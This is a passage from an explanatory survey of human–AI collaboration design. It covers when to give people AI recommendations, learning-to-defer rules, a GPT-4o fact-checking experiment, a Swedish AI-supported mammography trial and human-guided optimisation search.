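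The machine could also give no recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a text. Some received a yes-or-no recommendation, some received one with an explanation or with tools to explore other interpretations, and some explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. The experiment measured how well people distinguished texts that contained the theme from texts that didn't, and separately how readily they said "present". As the title indicates, the designs differed in their effect on the second measure but not the first. Counting correct answers can miss such a shift, because extra false alarms may offset the themes that people no longer overlook. Whether the shift matters depends on whether a false alarm or an overlooked theme does more harm.

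### Who should produce the options?

The Navy operators did worse when the machine led the search for a plan, but teams in a recent experiment did better when a machine supplied most of their ideas. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams of Chinese students 40 minutes to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best, and 10 on a final review. Huang and colleagues randomly varied when each team could use a language model.

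| Access to the model | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| None | 4.39 |
| During selection only | 4.52 |
| During search only | 4.88 |
| Throughout | 4.87 |

Teams that had access to the model for 15 minutes during search scored 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than teams that had access to the same model for 15 minutes during selection. Teams with access during selection did not clearly score higher than teams with no model.

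The explanation that Huang and colleagues offer is that early ideas have to compete for a place, while late ones often get in without a comparison. Suppose a team has *n* ideas of its own and keeps the best *k*. The model can add *a* ideas before the selection, or the team can add *r* ideas afterwards without comparing them. The advantage of early access is then the sum of three terms:

- Larger pool: M(n + a) − M(n)
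- Dilution by unscreened ideas: r / (k + r) × (M(n) − μ)
- Less time to develop each idea: h(B / k) − h((B + β) / (k + r))

M is the expected average quality of the best *k* ideas in a pool of a given size, and μ is the average quality of an idea. B is the time available for development, β is the extra development that the model makes possible, and h is the gain in quality from developing an idea.

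Suppose an idea's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best three of four ideas average 60, and the best three of 20 average about 90. The larger pool therefore raises the average quality of the selected ideas by about 30 points, even though the machine's ideas are no better than the team's. If a team with only four ideas keeps its best three and later adds two unscreened ones, the average drops from 60 to 56. The third term can be positive or negative, depending on how much the model helps with development.

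The teams' records fit this account. Teams with early access had about 20 distinct ideas when the search ended, while teams without the model had about four, which they cut to fewer than three proposals. Teams with late access started selecting from a small pool and then reopened the search. In that stage, 29 per cent of their requests were for new options, compared with 11 per cent for teams that had the model throughout. The late-access teams submitted 73 per cent more proposals than teams without the model, and only 5 per cent of their final text had existed in any form before selection began. Some of the late material went into the submission without appearing in the team's chat, so other members may never have discussed it.

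The comparison does not isolate timing perfectly, because the model had instructions to supply many ideas during search but to refine and evaluate them during selection. The ranking also depends on the value of variety, since adding just 0.1 points per proposal would put late access ahead of no access. The experiment had no condition in which the model chose among the ideas, so it can't show that people choose better than the model.

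It does suggest a reason machine-led generation helped here but not in the Navy experiment. The students received many separate ideas and had time to compare them, while the users of interface 3 got a finished plan and had lost access to the tables they might have used to build another. If this is right, the generator score matters less than whether the person has real alternatives and the means to judge them. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately.

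Early access also has a drawback, as the number of ideas that teams drafted themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who turned to a language model only after thinking alone had ideas less similar to the model's and felt more strongly that the ideas were their own. Huang and colleagues see no conflict with their own result, because people in *Timing Matters* used the model before any selection, whether they turned to it early or late. A team could therefore think alone first, then ask the model for more ideas, and then choose.

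People can also narrow the search before the machine starts. In *When Should AI Follow?* (2025), the task was to predict how share prices would react to merger announcements. An expert used economic theory to choose five characteristics of a deal and tried them three at a time, which gives ten combinations. A statistical learning method then tuned the formula for each combination. This approach made smaller errors than a brute-force machine search, but neither beat a naive forecast, since the reactions were mostly unpredictable. Restricting the search was useful because it kept the machine from finding patterns in noise, but the result doesn't show that the expert could predict the reactions.

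People may be unable to follow a prescribed sequence, even a good one. In a field experiment reported in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), some pairs of workers had to discuss a document together and then draft it jointly with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, while other pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The pairs with the prescribed method produced worse documents, and their odds of producing one at all were about an eighth of the other pairs'. The protocol probably required extra time and coordination, which a designer has to consider when assigning roles.

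### Dividing the work or supporting each other

Some researchers think that scoring who does what is the wrong place to start. Dekker and Woods argued against Fitts's list that functions can't simply be swapped between people and machines, because giving a function to a machine creates new tasks for the person. When software takes over the search for diversion plans, for example, the controller has to understand plans they didn't make, notice what the plans leave out and guess what the software will do next. A score for how well the software generates plans doesn't cover these new tasks.

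Jamieson and Skraaning object to the evidence as well. They doubt that experiments on levels of automation can predict performance in complex work such as running a nuclear plant, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. They would rather study such work directly and draw design principles from it. They also use the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined to test how consistent the evidence is. Several showed no trade-off at all, so the averages are a weak basis for predicting what will happen in one control room.

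Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich propose starting from how the person and the machine depend on each other. In their method, interdependence analysis, the designer lists the capacities each task requires, then asks who could perform the task and whether the other party's support would be necessary, helpful or impossible. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) calls dependence "hard" if the task fails without the other party and "soft" if the other party only makes the task faster or more reliable.

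An analysis of the storm might include these rows:

| Task | Performer | Support from the other side | What the designer has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out which airports are within range | Software | Not needed | Nothing further |
| Keep arrivals within an airport's refuelling capacity | Software | Necessary: only the controller has heard about the fuel truck | A way to enter a temporary limit |
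| Give urgent flights priority | Controller | Helpful: the software can show how each choice delays the others | A quick preview of the effects |
| Notice outdated information | Controller | Helpful: the software knows when each report arrived | The age of each report, shown beside the plan |

Cummings and Bruni's scheme would summarise much of this as a generator score near 0, meaning that the person and the machine contribute equally. The table also shows what has to pass between them. A designer who reads only the score might build a screen for editing plans but forget the box for entering the limit on arrivals.

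Centeio Jorge and colleagues extend the method by also asking whether each party is willing to take the role and whether circumstances allow it. A person may be happy to carry a light object alone but not with a robot, and may welcome the robot's help with a heavy one. In the storm, a controller may be able to check every route but not have the time. Circumstances also include permission, since a rule may forbid the machine from taking certain actions.

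Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated their version of interdependence analysis in two interviews with two people each and a focus group of five experts. The participants thought it showed promise as an aid to decisions and discussion. Unlike the Navy experiment, which had flaws but did measure performance, the researchers did not test whether teams designed this way perform better.

Defenders of levels reply that critics expect too much from them. Wickens, who helped create the four-stage model, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) defends levels as a shared language for designers, engineers, commanders and policy-makers. It gives eight levels descriptive names, such as "task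 delegation" and "goal delegation", and shows for each whether the operator is in, on or out of the loop.

Van Tuijn and colleagues tried the scheme on a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts compared a design with task delegation at every stage to one with goal delegation at every stage, and had no clear preference. The researchers then built a mixed design and showed it to two other experts. In this design, the system gathers and interprets information largely by itself and proposes ranked actions, which the operator can overrule. Routine manoeuvres go ahead automatically, while critical actions wait for the operator. The experts preferred different levels of delegation at different stages, though four people's opinions are weak evidence.

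The example also shows how a shared label can mislead. In this design, a "human-approved" action goes ahead after the operator agrees or a visible countdown runs out. The scheme classes the operator as in the loop, but someone whose silence counts as consent is on the loop, like a Patriot operator with 15 seconds to object.

A designer can use the two approaches together. The three scores are a quick way to compare systems and to spot a veto that nobody has time to use, while an interdependence table shows the designer what to build. Neither predicts how well the team will perform, so the designer still has to test it.

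### Shifting roles during the work

A fixed division of work between person and machine may stop working when conditions change. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, blames many of automation's unexpected failures on designers who fix its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation changes the division according to the situation, the team's performance or the operator's state.

The operator, the machine or a rule set beforehand can trigger a change in who does what. Operators seem to make some sensible shifts unprompted. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, participants used the automation more often under time pressure, though they didn't clearly change how they solved the problem. The student teams with access to the language model throughout used 58 per cent of their requests for new ideas during search and only 11 per cent during selection. But they had a clear timetable,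 and the instructions for each stage encouraged this pattern. An overloaded operator has no such help and may be too busy to notice that it's time to hand work over.

A rule set beforehand avoids that problem. In the naval design, the crew decides before a mission which actions need approval and which the system may take alone. They can also lock critical actions so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. The rule is predictable, but it covers only the situations that someone foresaw. Van Tuijn and colleagues also warn of mode confusion, in which an operator is mistaken about who is in control. Each additional switch is another chance for that mistake, so a visible sign of the current mode matters as much as the rule.

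None of these studies compared the three triggers on the same task, so the choice between them rests mainly on argument. A machine could monitor the workload and take over routine routes before the controller falls behind. Handing work back is harder, because the controller first has to catch up with the situation. The machine must also detect that it needs help. TechDispatch (2025), a regulators' paper on human oversight, lists as a flawed assumption the belief that automated systems will transfer control to people in unusual situations. If the software has no report about the fuel truck, it has nothing to trigger a handover. The controller therefore needs a way to take back part of the work without waiting for the software to offer it.

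## Which cases should go to the person?

A case should go to the person when their chance of getting it right, minus a penalty for asking them, is higher than the machine's. This is the simplest deferral rule, which determines when a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of expected losses, for a machine that is already trained.

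Suppose software predicts which flights will be late. On flights of a certain kind, it is right 80 per cent of the time and the controller is right 86 per cent of the time. If being asked about each one distracts the controller enough to lose the equivalent of four points of accuracy on other work, these flights should go to the controller, because the net 82 per cent is higher than the software's 80. If the loss is seven points, the net is 79 per cent, and the software's prediction should be used.

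It is difficult to estimate the machine's and the person's accuracy on this kind of flight before anyone knows the outcome. An older method, rejection learning, avoids estimating the person's accuracy by handing over every case where the machine's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved that rejection learning is equivalent to a method that accounts for the person only if the person does equally well on every case.

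People rarely perform equally well on every case. In an example from Madras and colleagues, a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide even when it is uncertain. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues called their alternative to relying only on the model's uncertainty "learning to defer", because the system learns from the person's past decisions which cases they handle well or badly.

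### Training the machine and the rule together

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat deferral as one more possible answer. For each flight, the model divides a total of 1 between "late", "on time" and "ask the controller", then picks the option with the largest share. It learns the shares from past flights by minimising this loss:

- Loss = −log(share of the right answer) − m × log(share of "ask the controller")

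Here m is 1 if the controller was right about that flight and 0 if not. Giving "ask" a large share therefore helps the model only on flights that the controller tends to get right.

With enough data, the shares become proportional to the chance of each answer and to the controller's chance of being right. Suppose 70 per cent of flights of some kind are late and the controller is right about 80 per cent of all flights of that kind. The shares of the three options are then in the ratio 70 : 30 : 80. "Ask" has the largest share, so the software passes the flight to the controller. If the controller were right about only 60 per cent, "late" would have the largest share and the software would decide. Picking the largest share applies the deferral rule with no penalty for asking, though a designer can add one.

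Training the model and the hand-over rule together matters most when the model is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of patients and a doctor who is always right about the larger one. The model can only separate sick from healthy with a single straight line, and no line works for both groups. If the model is trained alone, its line is a compromise that suits neither group. Training it with the hand-over rule sends the larger group to the doctor, so the line only has to separate sick from healthy patients in the smaller group.

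A model flexible enough to handle both groups gains less from this, so a hospital that already owns a strong model can reasonably leave it unchanged and learn only the hand-over rule. Either way, the hospital needs records of the doctor's decisions along with the right answers. A designer needs the same records to get around Peng and colleagues' theorem.

### Limited time and changing experts

A rule that assigns each case separately may send the controller thirty flights at once. In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta instead start with a fixed amount of human time and ask where it helps most. They used data from a 2019 experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten classes, such as breeds of dog, with or without advice from an AI that got 77 right.

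One simulation had 100 images and enough labour for 100 human judgements. The best plan let the AI alone classify the 64 images for which its confidence was highest, and had one person judge each of another 16 with AI advice. That left 84 judgements for the 20 hardest images, or about four people for each.

| Who classified the images | Gain over one unaided person per image |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 8.9 points |
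| One person with AI advice for every image | 11.7 points |
| The mixed plan | 19.5 points |

Letting the AI replace people on selected images produced 16.9 of the 19.5 points, and moving the freed people to harder images produced 3.0. The AI's advice contributed nothing (−0.4). The image model is now very old, so the split of 64, 16 and 20 doesn't generalize. The gain from moving people to hard cases is more likely to last, since it depends on having people to spare.

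The person's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of the women without cancer in the early morning, but only 71.7 per cent by late morning. Mou and colleagues' hand-over rule uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, so that someone who has started making mistakes gets fewer cases. It did better than a rule that ignores time, though only with simulated experts.

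In real use, the system can track the expert's performance only through cases it has handed over, and only after somebody has checked the answers. Between hand-overs, Mou and colleagues' system keeps using the last available result. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it may therefore miss that the radiologist has recovered after lunch. Sending an occasional case just to check would solve this, but would cause some extra errors.

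A different problem is that adding experts can make the machine worse at the cases it keeps. Suppose ten controllers each judge 80 per cent of the flights in the earlier example correctly, and a designer extends Mozannar and Sontag's loss by giving each controller an "ask" option. The ten options then take eight ninths of the total, leaving "late" and "on time" together with one ninth, compared with more than half when there was one controller. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) finds that adding up the experts in this way inherently weakens the training of the model's own predictions.

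### Comparing the person with the machine at each probability

These methods mostly take the person's accuracy on a case as given, but that accuracy also depends on what the system shows them. Someone who sees a prediction with 90 per cent confidence may follow it, dispute it or stop examining the case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) measures this response directly.

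The task is to judge whether a statement is true. The machine gives a calibrated probability, x, that it is. If the machine decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below, so its accuracy is max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two. V(x) is the accuracy of people who see x, do their own research and then decide. The machine should decide wherever max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x), and the person wherever V(x) is higher.

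The table applies this to estimates from their experiment.

| Machine's probability that the statement is true (x) | Machine's accuracy, max(x, 1 − x) | Person's accuracy, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Machine |
| 0.33 | 67% | 67% | Either |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.65 | 65% | 67% | Person |
| 0.69 | 69% | 69% | Either |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Machine |

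This leaves out the time a person spends on each statement. If saving that time is worth five points of accuracy, the machine should also decide at 0.65, where the person is only two points more accurate.

A rational person would never do worse than the machine in this table, because they could always copy its answers. People who saw 0.81 could have been right 81 per cent of the time by answering "true" without any research. They were right 79 per cent of the time, so they must sometimes have rejected good advice.

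V(x) can also predict how accurate people will be if the system shows them less information. Suppose x is 0.24 for half the statements and 0.81 for the other half. People who see these numbers are right 76 per cent of the time on average. If the system shows only that about half of the statements are true, V predicts that people will be right roughly 63 per cent of the time. Hiding the numbers lowers accuracy here because V is convex (its curve dips in the middle). Agarwal and colleagues found that V is roughly convex throughout, so the best policy is to show people the exact probability on every case they get.

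The prediction assumes that only the probability matters, not how the system arrived at it or worded it. People told "0.7" must do as well on statements that all have a probability of 0.7 as on an even mixture of statements with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. This can't be exactly true, but if it is close enough, a designer can measure one curve and calculate the results of any such policy without testing each one.

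### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

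Overall, people were right 73.5 per cent of the time and the machine 73.3 per cent, but the table shows that people did better between 0.33 and 0.69 and the machine did better outside that range. Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to choose five policies and predict how each would do. They registered the plan for the second stage in August 2024, under the title *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), and ran that stage in September with 2,000 new people. Each person judged eight statements under every policy.

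| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
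| People decide everything without the machine | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the machine, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the machine are also somewhat easier for people, which their assumption rules out.

The best policy beat the machine alone by 1.6 points and unaided people by 6.0, so it achieved a small amount of synergy. Nearly all the gain came from sending the right cases to people. Once the machine had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because a probability of 0.45 or 0.6 carries little information about a statement. Fügener and colleagues got the same result in their simulation with images,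 even though the task and the AI were different.

Dividing the cases also saved a lot of time. When people judged every statement with the machine's probability on screen, they spent about 45 seconds on each. Under the best policy, the average over all statements fell to about 20 seconds, because people never saw the statements the machine decided. Hiding the probability on the remaining statements lowered the average to 16 seconds, mainly because the machine then decided a wider range of cases. A designer who wants to save time might well prefer this simpler policy.

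### Why people rejected good advice

People may ignore a good machine because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. To tell these apart, Agarwal and colleagues used the statements people judged without the machine to estimate what those people had learned from their own research. They then examined whether people reacted more or less strongly to their own evidence and to the machine's probability than an ideal reasoner would.

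In a simple version of this comparison, an ideal reasoner gives both sources a weight of 1. Participants gave the machine a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. At a weight of 1.6, a person whose evidence justifies 80 per cent confidence is about 90 per cent confident. Participants' answers also showed overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 per cent were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

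Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2. Correcting people's tendency to give the machine too little weight would have added only 0.1. People also put in less effort when the machine was confident, spending about 40 per cent less time at a probability of 1 than at 0.5, but this had little effect on the quality of their evidence.

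Urging this group to trust the AI more would therefore have left most of the problem unsolved. The problem also persisted through 40 statements, even though participants saw the right answer after each one. These findings may not apply to professionals. In an earlier experiment, Agarwal and others found nearly the reverse among radiologists, who gave a weight of 0.87 to their own evidence and only 0.26 to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it, but two experiments with different tasks can't establish this.

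### The same calculation with a stronger model

Because the curve V describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could reuse it with a better machine. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, rate 5,000 of the statements, then calculated how the policies would perform.

| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
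| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best collaboration beats full automation by only about 0.4 points, by the paper's estimate. People would still check 139 of every 1,000 statements, but most of these lie near the edges of the range where people do better, so the checks would add only about four right answers, or one for every 35 checks. With GPT-4o, each additional right answer took about 20 checks. Even a small penalty for asking a person would remove many of these cases from the person's list.

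Letting people decide every case now lowers accuracy. When they see Sol's probability and make the final decision, accuracy is more than three points lower than Sol's alone. With GPT-4o, the same arrangement was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone.

These figures are calculated, because nobody has repeated the experiment with Sol, and they probably overestimate how well people would do. V(0.5) is 62 per cent for statements on which a model without web access was uncertain, and participants could often settle these with a quick search. Statements on which Sol is still uncertain after a search are likely to be harder for people too. In the terms of Amin and colleagues, web search increases the overlap between the information available to the machine and what the person can find out.

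Some of the remaining errors are in the answer key. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that 12 of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous. This leaves even fewer real mistakes for a person to correct. But people have little private information when they check facts in Wikipedia, so the result is weaker evidence about jobs where people learn things that never reach the machine.

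### One radiologist or two

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer and radiologists are scarce. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

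1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations got each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10 they first read the images unaided, then looked at marks the AI had placed on suspicious areas.
4. The system flagged the riskiest 1 per cent. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

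In earlier studies of old images, examinations with a score of 10 contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening found. A second reader of the other nine tenths of examinations therefore had few cancers left to find.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The workload and the number of cancers found come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years.

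| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support raised detection from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, with 44 per cent fewer readings and no loss of specificity. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment can give, because the radiologists were treating real patients and the researchers followed the women for two years.

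The higher sensitivity in the AI group should be interpreted with caution. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the standard group. Two random groups of almost the same size should develop about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Most of these extra cancers must have counterparts in the standard group that stayed undiagnosed for the whole two years. Many were small invasive tumours, and finding them early may save lives. But some might never have caused harm, and the trial can't yet distinguish those from the ones that would have. Fewer interval cancers would be the clearest sign of benefit, but the difference between the groups, 82 with AI and 93 without, was small enough to be due to chance.

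The trial also changed several things at once. The radiologists had risk scores, marks on the images and a strong instruction about the top 1 per cent, so the better detection may have come more from these aids than from the way the AI assigned readers. The reduction in work did come from the assignment. No group of women had their images read by the AI alone, so the trial shows augmentation but can't show synergy. It also didn't compare cut-offs, so a second reader might be worth having for scores of 9 as well as 10, or only for the top half of the 10s.

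The study used one reading centre, one make of scanner and 16 mostly experienced radiologists, so results may differ elsewhere. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German programme with 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI: 6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. However, the programme did not assign women at random. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method.

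### When the machine is confident and wrong

In the Swedish system, at least one radiologist read every scan. A system that decides its confident cases alone lacks this protection when it is missing a fact, such as the shortage of fuel trucks in the storm. It may still be highly confident in its plan, and a rule that hands over only doubtful cases would then never show that plan to the controller.

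V(x) doesn't solve this, because it is an average over all cases with the same x. If people correct a few disastrous plans at 0.95 but spoil a larger number of good ones, the average comes out in the machine's favour. Learning to defer can do slightly better, since it can use recorded signs that the person tends to know more, such as an airport with frequent equipment trouble. It can't detect a surprise that left no trace in the data, so the controller still needs a way to take over a case unprompted.

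Calibration can also drift. When a machine reports 0.9 confidence, it may be right only 75 per cent of the time after the airlines change their timetables, even if it was right 90 per cent of the time last year, and it will go on deciding those cases alone. Recalibrating it requires the right answers to recent cases, but if people check only the cases they receive, nobody collects answers for the confident ones. Sending people a small random sample of confident cases would reveal the drift, though each of these referrals would be unnecessary under the deferral rule. In breast screening, interval cancers provide a similar check, but they can take up to two years to come to light.

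People may change too once they see only hard cases. In the short run they seem to adjust well. In the second-stage policy that withheld the machine's probability, people judged uncertain statements knowing only that 57 per cent of them were true, and their accuracy matched the 64 per cent that V predicted. But each participant judged only eight statements this way. A controller who sees nothing but disputed flights for three years may tire faster, or lose the sense of what a normal flight looks like. The Swedish trial can't settle this either, because its radiologists continued to read easy scans.

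When a law or an employer requires a person to make every decision, the designer can choose only what to show that person. In the fact-checking experiment, this restriction lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o, and by the later calculation it would lower it by 3.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the machine's probability is clearly worthwhile in such cases, since it raised people's accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent. Showing the probability as one of three levels worked as well as showing an exact number, which is useful for a busy screen.

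A designer could also exaggerate the machine's probability so that overconfident people give it enough weight, for instance by showing 1 whenever the estimate is 0.75 or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7 per cent, almost as much as automating the confident cases, if people took the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3 per cent, slightly below the 73.5 per cent predicted for showing them the actual estimate.

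## How can an operator steer an optimisation algorithm?

An operator can steer an optimisation algorithm by changing the plan it starts from, the parts of the plan it may alter, the rules a plan must obey, or the weights in the objective function. In experiments from the early 2000s, people who directed the search often reached better-scoring plans sooner than the computer did alone, though giving the computer more time removed much of this advantage. Changing the rules or the weights can also add information that the computer could not produce however long it ran, but few experiments have measured the benefit.

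Steering suits problems that a deferral rule can't divide between the operator and the algorithm. The plan for 30 diverted aircraft is a single case, but the controller may want to correct three routes and leave the other 27 to the algorithm.

### Five entry points

| What the controller does | Example from the storm | What changes inside the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the current plan | Moves two aircraft to another airport | The plan from which the next search starts |
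| Restricts the search | Keeps twenty good routes and re-runs the other ten | The set of plans the search can reach |
| Adds or relaxes a constraint | Allows at most three arrivals at the airport with one fuel truck | The set of plans that count as acceptable |
| Reweights the objective function | Makes a tonne of fuel count for more against a minute of delay | The ranking of acceptable plans |
| Says in words what is wrong | "Too many aircraft are going to the small airport" | Nothing, until a language model turns the words into one of the other four |

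Editing a plan and restricting the search don't change how the algorithm scores plans. If the controller moves two aircraft away from the airport with one fuel truck and restarts the search, the algorithm may move them back because the old plan still scores better. Locking those two aircraft prevents that, but the algorithm may then send two others instead. A limit on arrivals applies to every aircraft, so private information like this belongs in a constraint.

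Editing solutions by hand can also help operators judge how far to trust the software. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) recommends that operators be able to change any part of a solution and immediately see the effect on its score. It cites two controlled experiments in which people who could do this trusted the software about as much as it deserved, while people who only received feedback on the solving process trusted it too much.

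Liu and colleagues point out that an operator can add only the kinds of constraint that the solver (the program that searches for the best plan) can handle. A linear solver, for example, can't use a constraint that multiplies two quantities it has yet to choose. New constraints can also leave no acceptable plan. If 30 aircraft need fuel and the controller's limits allow only 25 arrivals in total, somebody has to decide which limit to relax.

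### How human-guided search works

The best-studied way to restrict a search comes from a project at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, which Klau, Lesh and colleagues (2009) describe in *Human-guided search*. Its algorithms mostly use local search, which starts from one complete plan and tries small changes, or moves, such as swapping two neighbours in a queue. The operator marks each element of the plan with one of three mobilities:

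- High: the algorithm may choose this element and move it.
- Medium: the element may shift, but only as a side effect of moving a high-mobility element.
- Low: the element stays where it is.

Suppose seven aircraft are waiting to land and the only possible move is to swap two neighbours. The controller sets the third aircraft to low, the fifth and sixth to medium, and the rest to high. The first two aircraft can swap, which gives two orders. The last four can take any order that keeps the fifth ahead of the sixth, which gives twelve. The algorithm therefore has 2 × 12 = 24 landing orders to consider instead of 5,040. (Klau and colleagues, who use the same example without the aircraft, give 12, apparently leaving out the swap of the first two.)

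A search that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck at a plan that no single move can improve, even if a much better plan is several moves away. Tabu search escapes by accepting worse plans for a while and temporarily forbidding moves that would undo its recent ones. The guided version works like this:

1. Score every plan that is one permitted move away from the current plan.
2. Make the best of these moves, even if it makes the plan worse.
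3. If the new plan is the best so far, save it.
4. Set the elements that have just changed to medium for a fixed number of rounds, so that the algorithm can't simply reverse the move.
5. If the search keeps changing the same elements, set those elements to medium for one round, which forces a move somewhere else.
6. Return to step 1, and continue until the operator stops the search.

Step 5 applies when the average diversity of recent moves falls below a minimum that the operator can set. To measure diversity, the algorithm ranks the elements from most to least often changed and divides each element's rank by the number of elements. Among 100 elements, the most changed has a diversity of 0.01 and the least changed has 1. On one task, untangling a diagram, five minutes of search left an average of 85 crossing lines with no minimum, 38 with a minimum of 0.8 and 43 with 0.9.

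The algorithm controls its own search with the same three mobilities that the operator uses, so the operator can follow the search by watching the colours change on the screen. The operator can also edit the plan by hand, stop the search at any time, or go back to an earlier plan.

People used these controls to make changes that the algorithm was unlikely to find. In one task, a truck had to deliver as many packages as possible within a maximum distance. A good tactic was to drop a whole cluster of remote customers, set them to low mobility so that the search couldn't put them back, and restart. The algorithm rarely made this change because dropping only one or two customers from the cluster saves little distance. Most of these attempts failed, but a series of them often led to a new best route.

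### How much guidance helped

*Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) compared ten minutes of guided search with up to 150 minutes of the same algorithm running alone. One task was a truck-routing problem with 300 customers. In the other, people rearranged points within the rows of a diagram to minimise crossings between the connecting lines. Four students from selective universities did each task after two to four hours of training. The aim was to show that some people can guide a search, not that most can.

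On average, the unguided algorithm needed 61 minutes to match the results of ten guided minutes on the delivery task and 79 minutes on the crossing task. The second figure must be an underestimate, because the unguided algorithm still had not beaten nine of the 20 guided diagrams when the comparison ended at 150 minutes.

Human guidance looks less effective by score than by these times. The table shows how often the guided result was better or worse, and its average lead over all 20 trials, including the losses.

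| Time given to unguided search | Delivery: better, worse | Delivery: average lead | Crossing: better, worse, tied | Crossing: average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16, 4 | +1.2 | 14, 3, 3 | +1.5 |
| 20 minutes | 10, 10 | 0.0 | 11, 6, 3 | −0.2 |
| 60 minutes | 8, 12 | −0.5 | 10, 8, 2 | −1.2 |
| 150 minutes | 4, 16 | −1.0 | 9, 9, 2 | −2.1 |

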